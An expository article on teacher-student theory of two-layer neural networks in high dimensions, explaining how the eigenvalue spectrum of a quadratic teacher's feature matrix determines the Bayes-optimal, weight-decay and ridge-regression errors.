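# Teacher-student models of neural network learning in high dimensions: why the spectrum of the teacher's feature matrix governs learnability

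## The teacher-student setting and its limits of large dimension

A teacher-student model is an experiment with two neural networks. One network, the teacher, has fixed random weights and assigns a label to every input. The researcher trains the other network, the student, on inputs paired with the teacher's labels, then measures how closely the student matches the teacher on new inputs.

The teacher-student setting is useful because the researcher knows the target function exactly. Theorists can therefore calculate how much data is needed to learn it, then check the result on a computer. Nobody can do this calculation for recognizing cats in photographs, because nobody can write down the function that maps a photograph to the word "cat".

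Camilli, Tieplova and colleagues (2025), in *Information-theoretic reduction of deep neural networks to linear models*, name three things that make neural networks hard to analyse: the architecture, the structure of the data, and the dynamics of the training algorithm. Using random inputs without structure removes the second difficulty, and using an error bound that holds for every algorithm removes the third, which leaves the effect of the architecture. The bounds of classical learning theory depend on how well a class of functions can fit purely random labels. Krzakala (2019), in lecture slides, calls that a very pessimistic scenario, since real labels follow a rule. Teacher-student theory instead gives the typical error for one fully specified source of data.

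### The two-layer model and its errors

The input $x$ is a list of $d$ independent standard Gaussian numbers. The teacher has one hidden layer of $m^*$ neurons. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the inputs and applies an activation function $\sigma$, and the output adds up the results:

$$f^*(x)=\frac{1}{\sqrt{m^*}}\sum_{k=1}^{m^*}a_k^*\,\sigma\!\left(\frac{w_k^*\cdot x}{\sqrt d}\right)$$

The vectors $w_k^*$ are the rows of the first-layer weight matrix $W^*$, and their entries are independent standard Gaussians unless stated otherwise. The readout weights $a_k^*$ are often all set to 1. The factors $1/\sqrt d$ and $1/\sqrt{m^*}$ keep each neuron's input and the fluctuations of the output, respectively, of order one as the network grows. Each training label is the teacher's output plus Gaussian noise of variance $\Delta$: $y_i=f^*(x_i)+\sqrt{\Delta}\,z_i$ for $i=1,\dots,n$.

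The student has the same form, with its own width $m$ and weights $W$. Its test error is $\mathbb{E}_x\,(f_W(x)-f^*(x))^2$, the mean squared difference from the teacher on fresh inputs. This excludes label noise, so a student that reproduces the teacher has zero test error. Conventions vary between papers. *Bayes-optimal learning of an extensive-width neural network from quadratically many samples* (Maillard, Troiani and colleagues, 2024) rescales the error so that it equals 1 when there is no data, and adds the noise inside each neuron, before the activation.

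Two ways of choosing the student's prediction recur throughout the theory. Empirical risk minimisation (ERM) is the idealised version of ordinary training. It picks the weights that minimise

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(y_i-f_W(x_i)\big)^2+\lambda\,\lVert W\rVert_F^2$$

where $\lVert W\rVert_F^2$ is the sum of all squared weights and $\lambda$ is the strength of the weight decay. This is a definition of a minimum, and gradient descent may or may not arrive there.

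The benchmark is the Bayes-optimal prediction, made by a learner who knows everything about how the data arose (the activation, the widths, the noise level, the distribution of the teacher's weights) except the particular weights $W^*$. Bayes' rule gives this learner a posterior distribution over candidate weight matrices, given the $n$ examples. Under this posterior, the teacher's output $f^*(x)$ on a new input $x$ has a mean and a variance. The expected squared error of a guess $c$ is the variance plus the squared distance from $c$ to the mean. The best guess is therefore the mean, its expected squared error is the variance, and no algorithm can do better on average.

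The same reasoning gives the error of a single network drawn at random from the posterior. Given the data, that network and the teacher are independent draws from the same distribution, so their expected squared difference is twice the posterior variance, and therefore twice the error of the posterior mean.

### From storing patterns to learning a rule

Physicists developed this subject in the 1980s with methods they had built for disordered magnets. Early on, they asked how many random input-label pairs a perceptron, a network with a single layer of weights, can store, meaning fit without error. Zdeborova (2018) points out that this problem has no notion of generalisation error, because random labels follow no rule to learn. Elizabeth Gardner and Bernard Derrida addressed this by having a second perceptron supply the labels in *Three unfinished works on the optimal storage capacity of networks*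 (1989). Later authors usually credit them with the teacher-student setting, although Krzakala also lists work by Carnevali and Patarnello from 1987 and by Tishby, Levin and Solla from 1989. *Statistical Theory of Learning a Rule* (1989) treated the same problem with noisy examples and a "reference perceptron" as the source of the rule.

One result from that period concerns a teacher perceptron whose $d$ weights are each $+1$ or $-1$ and whose labels are the sign of the weighted sum. There are $2^d$ possible teachers, so identifying one takes $d$ bits. Each label supplies at most one bit, so at least $d$ examples are needed. The actual threshold is slightly higher. Barbier, Krzakala and colleagues (2017), in *Optimal Errors and Phase Transitions in High-Dimensional Generalized Linear Models*, put it at about 1.249 examples per weight, where the best achievable error drops abruptly to zero.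 *Learning by Steering the Neural Dynamics* (2025) gives about 1.245 and reports that exponentially many weight vectors fit all the labels below the threshold, while only the teacher does above it.

Seung, Sompolinsky and Tishby (1992) concluded in *Statistical mechanics of learning from examples* that, in general, lowering the error of a very large network by a fixed amount takes a number of examples proportional to the number of adjustable weights. They also found that the error of smooth networks eventually falls as an inverse power of the number of examples, whereas networks with discrete weights or hard thresholds can jump from poor to perfect performance.

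Most of these results relied on the replica method, a calculation from physics that averages over random data by studying several copies of the system at once. The method has a very good record, but it is not a proof. The review *Neural networks* (2023) says that work in the 1980s and 1990s produced results that rigorous techniques could not reach at the time. It adds that the work on training dynamics was mostly limited to the online setting, in which each example appears only once.

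Barbier and colleagues later proved the optimal errors for single-layer teachers. Aubin, Maillard and colleagues (2018), in *The committee machine*, extended the proof to a fixed number of hidden neurons, with the number of examples proportional to $d$ and under one unproven technical assumption. Their formulas also cover specialisation, an effect that physicists had described in the 1990s. Below a critical ratio $n/d$, every hidden neuron of the optimal student lines up equally with all of the teacher's neurons, so the student captures only their joint effect. Above it, each student neuron lines up with one teacher neuron.

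### Three senses of "learnable"

Aubin and colleagues also ran an efficient algorithm on the committee machine, a two-layer network of sign neurons whose readout weights all equal 1. The algorithm, approximate message passing, repeatedly updates an estimate of each weight together with its uncertainty, and specialists widely believe it to be the best efficient method for such problems. With many hidden neurons, the optimal error falls as roughly $1.25\,m^*d/n$. Over a large range of $n$ the algorithm instead stays at a poor error that does not tend to zero as examples accumulate. Data can therefore be sufficient in principle and still of no use to any known fast method, and the word "learnable" needs to be split:

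- Recoverable by any method: the Bayes-optimal error is zero, or at least better than a guess made without data.
- Recovered by ERM: the minimum of the training loss plus penalty has a low test error.
- Reached by gradient training: gradient descent, from a random start and in a reasonable time, arrives at such a solution.

A teacher with one hidden neuron and the activation $\sigma(z)=z^2$ shows how the amount of data needed depends on the goal and the algorithm. The task is to recover a vector from the squares of its projections, a problem known in optics as phase retrieval. Maillard and colleagues collect the thresholds for noiseless labels and Gaussian weights. Beating chance is possible once $n/d$ exceeds 1/2. Exact recovery is possible in principle from $n/d=1$, and approximate message passing achieves it from about 1.13. A different polynomial-time algorithm works down to 1, but it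 fails when the labels contain noise. According to several analyses, gradient-based training needs more data than the optimum.

Full-batch gradient descent uses the same $n$ examples at every step. *Mesoscopic learning dynamics of extensive-width neural networks* (2026) analyses one-pass gradient descent, which draws a new example for each step, so the number of steps equals the number of examples. A claim that $n$ examples suffice for one version does not carry over to the other without further argument.

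### How many examples, for how wide a teacher

Sharp thresholds appear only in the limit of large dimension. At finite size, the error depends on the particular teacher and examples drawn. As $d$ grows and the other sizes scale with it, these fluctuations average out, and the error of a single experiment approaches a fixed curve. Nguyen and Barbier (2026), in *Sharp feature-learning transitions and Bayes-optimal neural scaling laws in extensive-width networks*, report that their asymptotic predictions already match simulations at $d$ of about 100.

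We still have to decide how the teacher's width $m^*$ and the number of examples grow with $d$. The rule of Seung and colleagues suggests counting the teacher's weights. The first layer has $m^*d$ of them. When $d=1000$, a teacher with 2 neurons has 2,000 first-layer weights, and one with 500 neurons has 500,000.

When the width stays fixed as $d$ grows, the number of weights is of order $d$, and so is the number of examples needed. The classical work and the proofs by Barbier, Aubin and their colleagues cover this case. *Generalization performance of narrow one-hidden layer networks in the teacher-student setting* (Pérez Ortiz, Nwemadji and colleagues, 2025) treats widths that are large but still far smaller than $d$. There the student's neurons specialise once $n$ reaches a certain multiple of $m^*d$, as the number of weights would suggest. A student far wider than $d$ trains in the lazy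 regime, where its weights barely move from their starting values and it acts like linear regression on a fixed set of functions of the input.

Extensive width lies between these cases. Here $m^*=\kappa^*d$ for a fixed ratio $\kappa^*$, so the teacher has $\kappa^*d^2$ weights, and one would expect to need about $d^2$ examples to learn it. Cui, Zdeborová and Krzakala (2023) found in *Optimal Learning of Deep Random Networks of Extensive-width* that no method can beat linear regression with only about $d$ examples.

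Their argument starts from a single neuron. Its input $u=w_k^*\cdot x/\sqrt d$ behaves like a standard Gaussian number. For an activation with mean zero, one can split the output into a linear part and a remainder that is uncorrelated with $u$:

$$\sigma(u)=c_1u+r(u),\qquad c_1=\mathbb{E}[u\,\sigma(u)],\qquad \mathbb{E}[r(u)^2]=\mathbb{E}[\sigma(u)^2]-c_1^2$$

The linear parts of all the neurons sum to one linear function of $x$, which has only $d$ unknown coefficients. The remainders sum to a function with far more unknowns, and $n\sim d$ examples give no information about it, so the learner cannot distinguish it from extra label noise. The best achievable error is therefore the same as for a noisy linear target with signal variance $\rho=c_1^2$ and noise variance $\epsilon=\mathbb{E}[r(u)^2]+\Delta$. Ridge regression, which is linear regression with a penalty $\lambda$ on the squared coefficients,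 attains this error when $\lambda=\epsilon/\rho$.

The ReLU activation $\max(u,0)$, shifted to have mean zero, has $c_1=1/2$, so its linear part has variance 0.25. Its total variance is $1/2-1/(2\pi)\approx0.341$, which leaves about 0.091 for the nonlinear part. The test error therefore cannot fall below 0.091, or 27% of the total variance, however large the constant in $n\sim d$. With noiseless labels, the best ridge penalty is about $0.091/0.25\approx0.36$.

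Cui and colleagues checked the prediction with a teacher of 700 neurons in dimension 500 and the activation $\tanh(2u)$. Optimally tuned ridge regression matched the Bayes-optimal curve, and a trained network of width 1500 did no better. The quadratic activation has no linear part, since $\mathbb{E}[u\cdot u^2]=0$, so even the best possible student learns only the average label from $n\sim d$ examples.

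These formulas were conjectures, derived with the replica method. Camilli and colleagues proved them for odd, smooth activations and any fixed number of layers, by showing that one can replace the layers, one at a time, with a linear map plus Gaussian noise. When all layer widths are proportional to $d$, the discrepancy introduced by the replacement is at most of order

$$\left(1+\sqrt{\frac nd}+\frac nd\right)\frac{1}{\sqrt d}$$

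which vanishes as long as $n$ grows more slowly than $d^{3/2}$. So the reduction to a linear model holds for numbers of examples well beyond order $d$. Networks have to see much more data before their nonlinearity matters.

The situation changes at $n\sim d^2$. With this many examples, Cui and colleagues trained a student of width 30 on a ReLU teacher with 20 neurons in dimension 30, and the student reproduced the teacher up to an error of about $10^{-5}$. Kernel regression, which at this scale can learn only the best quadratic approximation of the teacher, had errors about a thousand times larger, and ridge regression did worse still. The experiment was small, and they gave no theory of the learning curve. Maillard and colleagues derived the first closed formula for the optimal error in this regime, for the quadratic activation. From here on, the natural measure of data is $\alpha=n/d^2$.

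### Eigenvalues of large random matrices

With a quadratic activation, the teacher enters the problem only through its feature matrix $S^*=W^{*\top}W^*/\sqrt{m^*d}$, so the theory at $n\sim d^2$ is about large symmetric matrices.

An eigenvector of a symmetric matrix is a direction that the matrix only stretches, and the eigenvalue is the stretching factor. Take $d=2$ and three neurons with weights $(1,1)$, $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$. Then

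$$W^\top W=\begin{pmatrix}2&1\\1&2\end{pmatrix}$$

The matrix maps $(1,1)$ to $(3,3)$ and leaves $(1,-1)$ unchanged, so its eigenvalues are 3 and 1. Their sum, 4, equals the trace, which is the sum of the diagonal entries. The sum of their squares, 10, equals the sum of the squared entries.

The rank of a symmetric matrix is the number of its nonzero eigenvalues. A single neuron with weights $(1,2)$ gives the feature matrix with rows $(1,2)$ and $(2,4)$, whose eigenvalues are 5 and 0, so its rank is one. A teacher with $m^*$ neurons and random weights has a feature matrix of rank $m^*$, or of rank $d$ if $m^*$ exceeds $d$. A narrow teacher, with $m^* < d$, has $d-m^*$ input directions with eigenvalue zero, and its output does not depend on them.

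A matrix with $d=1000$ has 1000 eigenvalues, which are easier to examine in a histogram than individually. For many kinds of random matrix, as $d$ grows, this histogram approaches a smooth curve, called the spectral density, that does not depend on the particular draw.

For a teacher with independent Gaussian weights, the curve is the Marchenko-Pastur law. In the normalisation of $S^*$, the nonzero eigenvalues fill the interval between

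$$x_\pm=\sqrt{\kappa^*}+\frac{1}{\sqrt{\kappa^*}}\pm2$$

with density

$$\rho(x)=\frac{\sqrt{\kappa^*}}{2\pi x}\sqrt{(x_+-x)(x-x_-)}$$

and if $\kappa^*<1$ a fraction $1-\kappa^*$ of all eigenvalues sits at zero. Consider a teacher with 250 neurons in dimension 1000, so that $\kappa^*=1/4$. It has 750 zero eigenvalues and 250 spread between 0.5 and 4.5. A teacher with 4000 neurons, $\kappa^*=4$, has all 1000 eigenvalues in the same interval, with the same shape of histogram. Random weights thus do not give equal eigenvalues. Even when all neurons are statistically alike, some directions of the input matter up to nine times as much as others.

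This description does not cover a teacher with a fixed number of neurons. Such a teacher has $m^*$ eigenvalues near $\sqrt{d/m^*}$, and the rest are zero. As $d$ grows, the nonzero eigenvalues become a vanishing fraction of the total, so the spectral density converges to a point mass at zero. *High-Dimensional Analysis of Gradient Flow for Extensive-Width Quadratic Neural Networks* (2026) therefore conjectures that a theory written for $n\sim d^2$ cannot capture such teachers, which need only about $d$ examples.

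For large $d$, the eigenvalues of a symmetric $d\times d$ noise matrix with independent Gaussian entries of variance $1/d$ ($2/d$ on the diagonal) follow the semicircle law, with density $\sqrt{4-x^2}/(2\pi)$ between $-2$ and $2$. When $d=1000$, a typical entry has size about 0.03, but the largest eigenvalue is close to 2 because many small entries can add up along a suitable direction. Multiplying the matrix by $s$ stretches the semicircle to the interval from $-2s$ to $2s$.

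A student's information about $S^*$ is imperfect, so the theory needs the spectrum of a signal matrix plus a noise matrix. The spectrum of a sum generally depends on the angles between the two matrices' eigenvectors as well as on their eigenvalues. For example, suppose two $2\times2$ matrices both have eigenvalues 1 and $-1$. If their eigenvectors coincide, the sum has eigenvalues 2 and $-2$, or 0 and 0 if the signs are opposed. If one set of eigenvectors lies at 45 degrees to the other, the sum has eigenvalues $\pm\sqrt2$. In high dimension, when the eigenvectors of one matrix point in random directions relative to the other's, the angles average out, and the spectrum of the sum depends only on the two separate spectra. The operation that combines them is free convolution, written $\boxplus$.

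For a noise matrix of strength $s$ there is a practical formula. Describe a spectral density $\rho$ by the function $g(z)=\int\rho(x)/(z-x)\,dx$, from which one can read the density back. If $g_0$ belongs to the signal, then the function $g$ of signal plus noise solves

$$g(z)=g_0\big(z-s^2g(z)\big)$$

With no signal at all, $g_0(z)=1/z$, and the equation becomes $s^2g^2-zg+1=0$. Its solution is the semicircle of radius $2s$, as it should be.

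For the teacher with $\kappa^*=1/4$, noise of strength $s=0.1$ spreads the spike of zeros into a narrow hump of radius about $2s\sqrt{1-\kappa^*}\approx0.17$. The teacher's nonzero eigenvalues start near 0.5, so a gap remains, and one can still tell from the noisy matrix which directions the teacher uses. At $s=1$ the hump and the teacher's eigenvalues merge, and the teacher's weaker directions are no longer visible as a separate group. Maillard and colleagues reduce learning a quadratic teacher to estimating its feature matrix under noise. Their formula for the Bayes-optimal error uses this free convolution of a Marchenko-Pastur law with a semicircle whose width depends on $\alpha$ and the label noise.

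## Why a quadratic network depends only on its teacher's feature matrix

Replacing a quadratic network with a matrix takes a few lines of algebra. Erba, Troiani and colleagues (2025), in *The Nuclear Route*, use a centred quadratic activation, which subtracts from each neuron's squared input its average over Gaussian inputs:

$$\sigma_k(u)=u^2-\frac{\lVert w_k\rVert^2}{d},\qquad u=\frac{w_k\cdot x}{\sqrt d}$$

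Centring removes only a constant from the output, and a network with a trainable bias could learn that constant anyway.

### From neurons to a matrix

The square of a weighted sum is linear in the matrix $xx^\top$, because $(w_k\cdot x)^2=\mathrm{Tr}[w_kw_k^\top xx^\top]$. Also $\lVert w_k\rVert^2=\mathrm{Tr}[w_kw_k^\top]$. Neuron $k$ therefore outputs $\mathrm{Tr}[w_kw_k^\top(xx^\top-I)]/d$. Summing over neurons, with $\sum_k w_kw_k^\top=W^\top W$, gives

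$$f_W(x)=\frac{1}{\sqrt m}\cdot\frac{\mathrm{Tr}[W^\top W(xx^\top-I)]}{d}=\frac{\mathrm{Tr}[S(xx^\top-I)]}{\sqrt d},\qquad S=\frac{W^\top W}{\sqrt{md}}$$

The same derivation reduces the teacher to $S^*$. *Scaling Laws and Spectra of Shallow Neural Networks* (Defilippis, Xu and colleagues, 2025) includes readout weights by replacing $w_k^*w_k^{*\top}$ with $a_k^*w_k^*w_k^{*\top}$ in the teacher's sum. A negative readout can then produce negative eigenvalues, which a student with all readouts equal to 1 cannot match. Erba and colleagues extend their results to students with readouts of $\pm1$ that have at least $d$ neurons of each sign.

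The noise that Maillard and colleagues add inside each neuron is also equivalent to noise on the label. Noise of variance $\Delta_{\text{in}}$ adds $2\sqrt{\Delta_{\text{in}}}\,uz+\Delta_{\text{in}}(z^2-1)$ to a neuron's centred output, which has variance $2\Delta_{\text{in}}(2+\Delta_{\text{in}})$. Over many neurons, these terms add up to nearly Gaussian label noise of the same variance.

The test error is also a simple function of the matrices. Let $A=S-S^*$ have eigenvalues $a_j$ and orthonormal eigenvectors $v_j$, and let $z_j=v_j\cdot x$. The student's output minus the teacher's is

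$$\frac{\mathrm{Tr}[A(xx^\top-I)]}{\sqrt d}=\frac{1}{\sqrt d}\sum_{j=1}^d a_j(z_j^2-1)$$

For a standard Gaussian $x$, the $z_j$ are independent standard Gaussians too. Each $z_j^2-1$ has mean 0 and variance 2, so the cross terms vanish when we square and average:

$$\frac12\,\mathbb{E}_x\big(f_W(x)-f^*(x)\big)^2=\frac{1}{d}\sum_{j=1}^d a_j^2=\frac{\lVert S-S^*\rVert_F^2}{d}$$

The student is perfect exactly when $S=S^*$. If the teacher has independent Gaussian weights, the eigenvalues of $S^*$ have mean $\sqrt{\kappa^*}$ and mean square $1+\kappa^*$. A student with $S=0$ then has $\lVert S-S^*\rVert_F^2/d = 1+\kappa^*$. The best guess without data, $S=\sqrt{\kappa^*}\,I$, lowers this to 1, and its prediction depends only on the length of $x$.

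The formula requires Gaussian inputs because other distributions can have fourth moments that weight the entries of $A$ unequally. Yang (2026), in *Spectral Indistinguishability and Learning-Curve Identifiability in Quadratic Networks*, constructs pairs of non-Gaussian input distributions that have the same spectral data but give different loss curves for the same teacher.

### Training as matrix sensing

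In terms of $S^*$, the training labels are

$$y_i=\mathrm{Tr}[X_iS^*]+\sqrt\Delta\,z_i,\qquad X_i=\frac{x_ix_i^\top-I}{\sqrt d}$$

The network's output is quadratic in $W$ but linear in $S$, so each label is a weighted sum of the entries of $S^*$, plus noise. The learner can compute the weights from the input. Recovering a matrix from such linear measurements is a known problem in signal processing called matrix sensing.

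Take $d=m^*=2$ and write $p$ and $r$ for the diagonal entries of $W^{*\top}W^*$ and $q$ for the off-diagonal entry. Multiplied by $2\sqrt2$, the teacher's output is

$$p(x_1^2-1)+2q\,x_1x_2+r(x_2^2-1)$$

The inputs $(1,1)$, $(2,1)$ and $(1,2)$ give $2q$, $3p+4q$ and $4q+3r$, so three noiseless labels determine the matrix. In dimension $d$ the matrix has $d(d+1)/2$ unknown entries, and that many noiseless labels from Gaussian inputs are enough to solve for them by linear algebra alone. For large $d$, this corresponds to $\alpha=1/2$. A learner that also uses structure in the matrix, such as low rank, may need fewer labels.

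Weight decay translates just as directly. The sum of squared weights is the trace of $W^\top W$, so

$$\lambda\lVert W\rVert_F^2=\lambda\sqrt{md}\;\mathrm{Tr}\,S$$

Since $S$ has no negative eigenvalues, its trace is its nuclear norm. The student's width $m$ limits the rank of $S$, because a sum of $m$ matrices of rank one has rank at most $m$. Conversely, a student of width $m$ can produce every $S$ of rank at most $m$ without negative eigenvalues. If $S$ has eigenvalues $s_j$ and eigenvectors $v_j$, give neuron $j$ the weights $(md)^{1/4}\sqrt{s_j}\,v_j$ and set the spare neurons to zero. Training is therefore equivalent to the problem that Girardin, Troiani and colleagues (2026), in *How Width and Data Shape Generalization Scaling Laws in Quadratic Neural Networks*, analyse:

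$$\min_{S\succeq0,\ \mathrm{rank}\,S\le m}\ \sum_{i=1}^n\big(y_i-\mathrm{Tr}[X_iS]\big)^2+\lambda\sqrt{md}\;\mathrm{Tr}\,S$$

Here $S\succeq0$ means that $S$ has no negative eigenvalues. When $m\ge d$, every such $S$ satisfies the rank condition, so the problem is convex, with a squared error and a linear penalty minimized over a convex set of matrices. The width then matters only through the product $\lambda\sqrt{md}=\lambda\sqrt\kappa\,d$. For example, a student with $\kappa=4$ and $\lambda=0.2$ solves the same problem as one with $\kappa=1$ and $\lambda=0.4$.

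When $m<d$ the problem is no longer convex. For example, $\mathrm{diag}(1,0)$ and $\mathrm{diag}(0,1)$ both have rank one and their average has rank two, so a student with one neuron can represent either matrix but not their average.

A penalty on squared weights becomes a linear penalty on $S$ because a quadratic neuron's output grows with the square of its weights. Defilippis and colleagues describe a simpler case of the same effect. In a linear network that multiplies each input coordinate by two weights $u$ and $w$, the effective coefficient is $\theta=uw$. Since $u^2+w^2\ge2|uw|$, the smallest penalty that gives $\theta$ is $2|\theta|$, reached when $|u|=|w|$. Weight decay on $u$ and $w$ thus amounts to the LASSO, the standard regression method that penalises absolute values and sets many coefficients to zero.

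### Neurons that no data can tell apart

Take a teacher in two dimensions with neurons $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$. Up to scale, its output is $x_1^2+x_2^2-2$. Now turn both neurons by 45 degrees, to $(1,1)/\sqrt2$ and $(-1,1)/\sqrt2$. The output is

$$\tfrac12(x_1+x_2)^2+\tfrac12(x_2-x_1)^2-2=x_1^2+x_2^2-2$$

which is the same function. No amount of data can reveal which pair of neurons the teacher has.

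Replacing $W$ by $OW$, for any orthogonal $m\times m$ matrix $O$, mixes the neurons but leaves the feature matrix unchanged, since $(OW)^\top(OW)=W^\top W$. *High-Dimensional Analysis of Gradient Flow for Extensive-Width Quadratic Neural Networks* therefore treats the teacher's feature matrix, not its weight vectors, as the object to recover. For the same reason, Ben Arous, Erdogdu and colleagues (2025), in *Learning quadratic neural networks in high dimensions*, conclude that comparing individual student neurons with teacher neurons may be uninformative. They measure how much of each teacher direction lies in the space that the student's neurons span. They also note that any quadratic teacher can be rewritten so that its neurons are orthonormal eigenvectors of its feature matrix and its readouts are the eigenvalues.

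Two copies of the neuron $(1,0)$ give a different function, $2x_1^2-2$. The matrix $W^\top W$ is now $\mathrm{diag}(2,0)$, with eigenvalues 2 and 0 instead of 1 and 1. Both teachers have the same trace, and hence the same weight decay penalty, but the learning problems differ. Suppose we know the eigenvalues but not the eigenvectors. If the eigenvalues are 1 and 1, the matrix must be the identity, so we need no data to learn it. If they are 2 and 0, the matrix is $2vv^\top$ for an unknown unit vector $v$. One noiseless label gives $|v\cdot x|$, which generally leaves two possible lines for $v$, and a second label normally decides between them.

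Mixing neurons and turning them in the input space coincide for the pair $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, but not in general. For the neurons $(2,0)$ and $(0,1)$, $W^\top W=\mathrm{diag}(4,1)$. Mixing them at 45 degrees gives $(2,1)/\sqrt2$ and $(-2,1)/\sqrt2$, which have the same feature matrix and so define the same function. Turning the original neurons by 45 degrees in the plane gives

$$W^\top W=\begin{pmatrix}2.5&1.5\\1.5&2.5\end{pmatrix}$$

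This is a different function, but its eigenvalues are still 4 and 1. Under the conditions below, it is exactly as hard to learn as the original.

### Why only the eigenvalues matter

If two teachers' symmetric feature matrices $S^*$ and $S'$ have the same eigenvalues, then $S'=R^\top S^*R$ for some rotation or reflection $R$. We want to show from three premises that the student's test error has the same distribution for both teachers.

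The quadratic activation ensures that the teacher affects the labels only through its matrix. Inserting $S'$ into the formula for the output gives

$$f_{S'}(x)=\frac{\mathrm{Tr}[R^\top S^*R(xx^\top-I)]}{\sqrt d}=f_{S^*}(Rx)$$

The rotated teacher gives $x$ the label that the original teacher gives $Rx$.

Rotating a Gaussian input $x$ to $Rx$ does not change its distribution. So if we take a training set from the teacher $S'$ and rotate each input from $x_i$ to $Rx_i$, the result has the same distribution as a training set from the teacher $S^*$.

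The learner must also treat all directions alike, which means that rotating the training inputs rotates the estimate and has no other effect. ERM with weight decay satisfies this condition. A matrix $S$ fits the inputs $x_i$ exactly as well as $RSR^\top$ fits the inputs $Rx_i$, and the two matrices have the same trace and rank. So if $\hat S$ is the solution for the rotated training set, $R^\top\hat SR$ is the solution for the original one. The errors are then equal as well:

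$$\lVert R^\top\hat SR-R^\top S^*R\rVert_F=\lVert\hat S-S^*\rVert_F$$

This argument holds exactly in every dimension, but it fails if the learning method favours some directions over others. Examples are penalising the absolute values of individual weights and training with Adam, a popular variant of gradient descent that rescales the step for each weight separately.

For the Bayes-optimal learner, the condition applies to the distribution the teacher was drawn from. Gaussian weights satisfy it because they are equally likely to produce $S^*$ and any rotated version of it, but weights of $\pm1$ do not. Maillard and colleagues still expect the same limiting error for other independent weights with the same mean and variance as Gaussian weights. They relate this to a conjecture by Guilhem Semerjian about denoising large matrices, whose validity they say is debated.

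### From a list of eigenvalues to a density

The rotation argument reduces the feature matrix to a list of $d$ eigenvalues, whereas the theory uses a smooth density. The test error is an average over $d$ directions, so a single eigenvalue of ordinary size has little effect on it. For example, moving one eigenvalue from 4.5 to 0.5 changes the mean squared eigenvalue by 0.02 when $d=1000$ and by 0.0002 when $d=100{,}000$. In the limit of large $d$, only the proportion of eigenvalues in each range matters.

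Erba and colleagues assume that the spectral density of $S^*$ converges to a limit with finite first and second moments. Their theorem gives the error of a wide student as a function of the limiting density, the sample ratio, the label noise and the weight decay. The teacher's weights do not have to be random. When they are independent Gaussians, the limiting density is the Marchenko-Pastur law, and the error depends on the teacher only through $\kappa^*$.

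Large $d$ also simplifies the measurements. For a fixed matrix $S$ with eigenvalues $s_j$,

$$\mathrm{Tr}[X_iS]=\frac{1}{\sqrt d}\sum_{j=1}^d s_j(z_j^2-1)$$

This is a sum of $d$ independent terms. If no eigenvalue dominates, the central limit theorem makes the sum nearly Gaussian, with variance $(2/d)\sum_js_j^2$. Replacing $X_i$ with a symmetric matrix of independent Gaussian entries would give the same variance. The Gaussian matrix is much easier to analyse because its entries are independent, while those of $x_ix_i^\top$ are all products of the same $d$ numbers.

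Xu, Maillard and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Limits of Matrix Sensing*, proved that this replacement does not change the limiting Bayes-optimal error when the distribution of $S^*$ is invariant under rotation. This proved the formula of Maillard and colleagues, which had rested on the replica method and a sketched proof. The proof excludes only $\kappa^*=1$, for technical reasons.

The central limit theorem does not apply to a teacher with one neuron. Its feature matrix has only one nonzero eigenvalue, close to $\sqrt d$, so one term of the sum remains and the noiseless label is proportional to $z^2-1$. Teachers with power-law eigenvalues cause a similar difficulty, since their largest eigenvalues also grow as $\sqrt d$. Defilippis and colleagues handle them by keeping the full list of eigenvalues in the equations at finite $d$. They have no proof that this is valid, but the predictions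 agree with simulations for $d$ between 100 and 800.

### What survives for other activations

When the data $x$ are Gaussian, the inputs $u_k=w_k\cdot x/\sqrt d$ to a network's neurons are jointly Gaussian, and their covariances are the overlaps $q_{kl}=w_k\cdot w_l/d$. Expanding the mean squared difference between student and teacher gives averages of products $\sigma(u_k)\sigma(u_l)$, each of which depends only on these overlaps. *Generalisation dynamics of online learning in over-parameterised neural networks* (2019) therefore writes the error in terms of the overlaps among student neurons, among teacher neurons, and between the two groups. Pérez Ortiz and colleagues do the same for general readout weights.

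The activation determines how the overlaps enter. For the centred quadratic,

$$\mathbb{E}[\sigma_k(u_k)\sigma_l(u_l)]=2q_{kl}^2$$

and the sum of squared overlaps among a network's neurons is proportional to the sum of the squared eigenvalues of its feature matrix. For the S-shaped activation $\mathrm{erf}(u/\sqrt2)$, *Maslow's Hammer for Catastrophic Forgetting* (2022) uses a formula that Saad and Solla derived in 1995, which amounts to

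$$\mathbb{E}[\sigma(u_k)\sigma(u_l)]=\frac2\pi\arcsin\frac{q_{kl}}{\sqrt{(1+q_{kk})(1+q_{ll})}}$$

This simplification does not hold for the erf activation. The neurons $(2,0)$ and $(0,1)$ have the same feature matrix as their mixtures $(2,1)/\sqrt2$ and $(-2,1)/\sqrt2$, so the two pairs compute the same function with a quadratic activation. With the erf activation, all readouts equal to 1 and no scale factors, the mean squared output is 0.92 for the first pair and 0.45 for the second. The eigenvalues 4 and 1 therefore do not determine the size of the teacher's output, let alone a student's error.

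In a quadratic network, a neuron with weights $w$ and positive readout $a$ is equivalent to one with weights $\sqrt a\,w$ and readout 1, so the readout is absorbed into the feature matrix. With the erf activation, the readout can't be absorbed this way and has a separate effect. *Statistical physics of deep learning* (2025) finds that, at extensive width, how closely an optimal student matches a ReLU teacher's neuron depends on that neuron's readout.

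### Ridge regression on the same features

The quadratic network's output is linear in $S$, so ordinary linear regression on the products $x_jx_k$ could learn the same function. In the experiments of Cui and colleagues, kernel regression was at a disadvantage because it could not represent the ReLU teacher at that sample size. Here, regression on the products can represent the teacher exactly, so comparing it with the network isolates the effect of the penalty. Ridge regression minimises the same squared error as the network, but penalises the sum of the squared entries of $S$ and allows negative eigenvalues.

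Its error has a simple form when the labels carry no noise and the penalty tends to zero. Below $d(d+1)/2$ examples, the ridge estimate is the orthogonal projection of $S^*$ onto the space that the matrices $X_1,\dots,X_n$ span. If we replace these by Gaussian matrices, that space is a random $n$-dimensional subspace of the $d(d+1)/2$-dimensional space of symmetric matrices. On average it captures a fraction $n/(d(d+1)/2)\approx2\alpha$ of the squared norm of any matrix. The remaining error is

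$$\frac12\,\mathbb{E}_x\big(f-f^*\big)^2=(1-2\alpha)\,Q^*,\qquad Q^*=\frac1d\sum_{j=1}^d(s_j^*)^2$$

where $s_j^*$ are the eigenvalues of $S^*$. The teacher enters only through $Q^*$, the second moment of its spectrum. A teacher with Gaussian weights and $\kappa^*=1/4$ has $Q^*=1.25$, and so does a teacher whose eigenvalues all equal $\sqrt{1.25}\approx1.12$. At $\alpha=1/4$ the formula gives 0.625 in both cases, although 75% of the first teacher's eigenvalues are zero and the second teacher depends only on the length of the input. Ridge regression reaches zero error at $\alpha=1/2$ for both. Label noise and a finite penalty change the learning curve, but Erba and colleagues note that $Q^*$ remains the only property of the teacher that matters.

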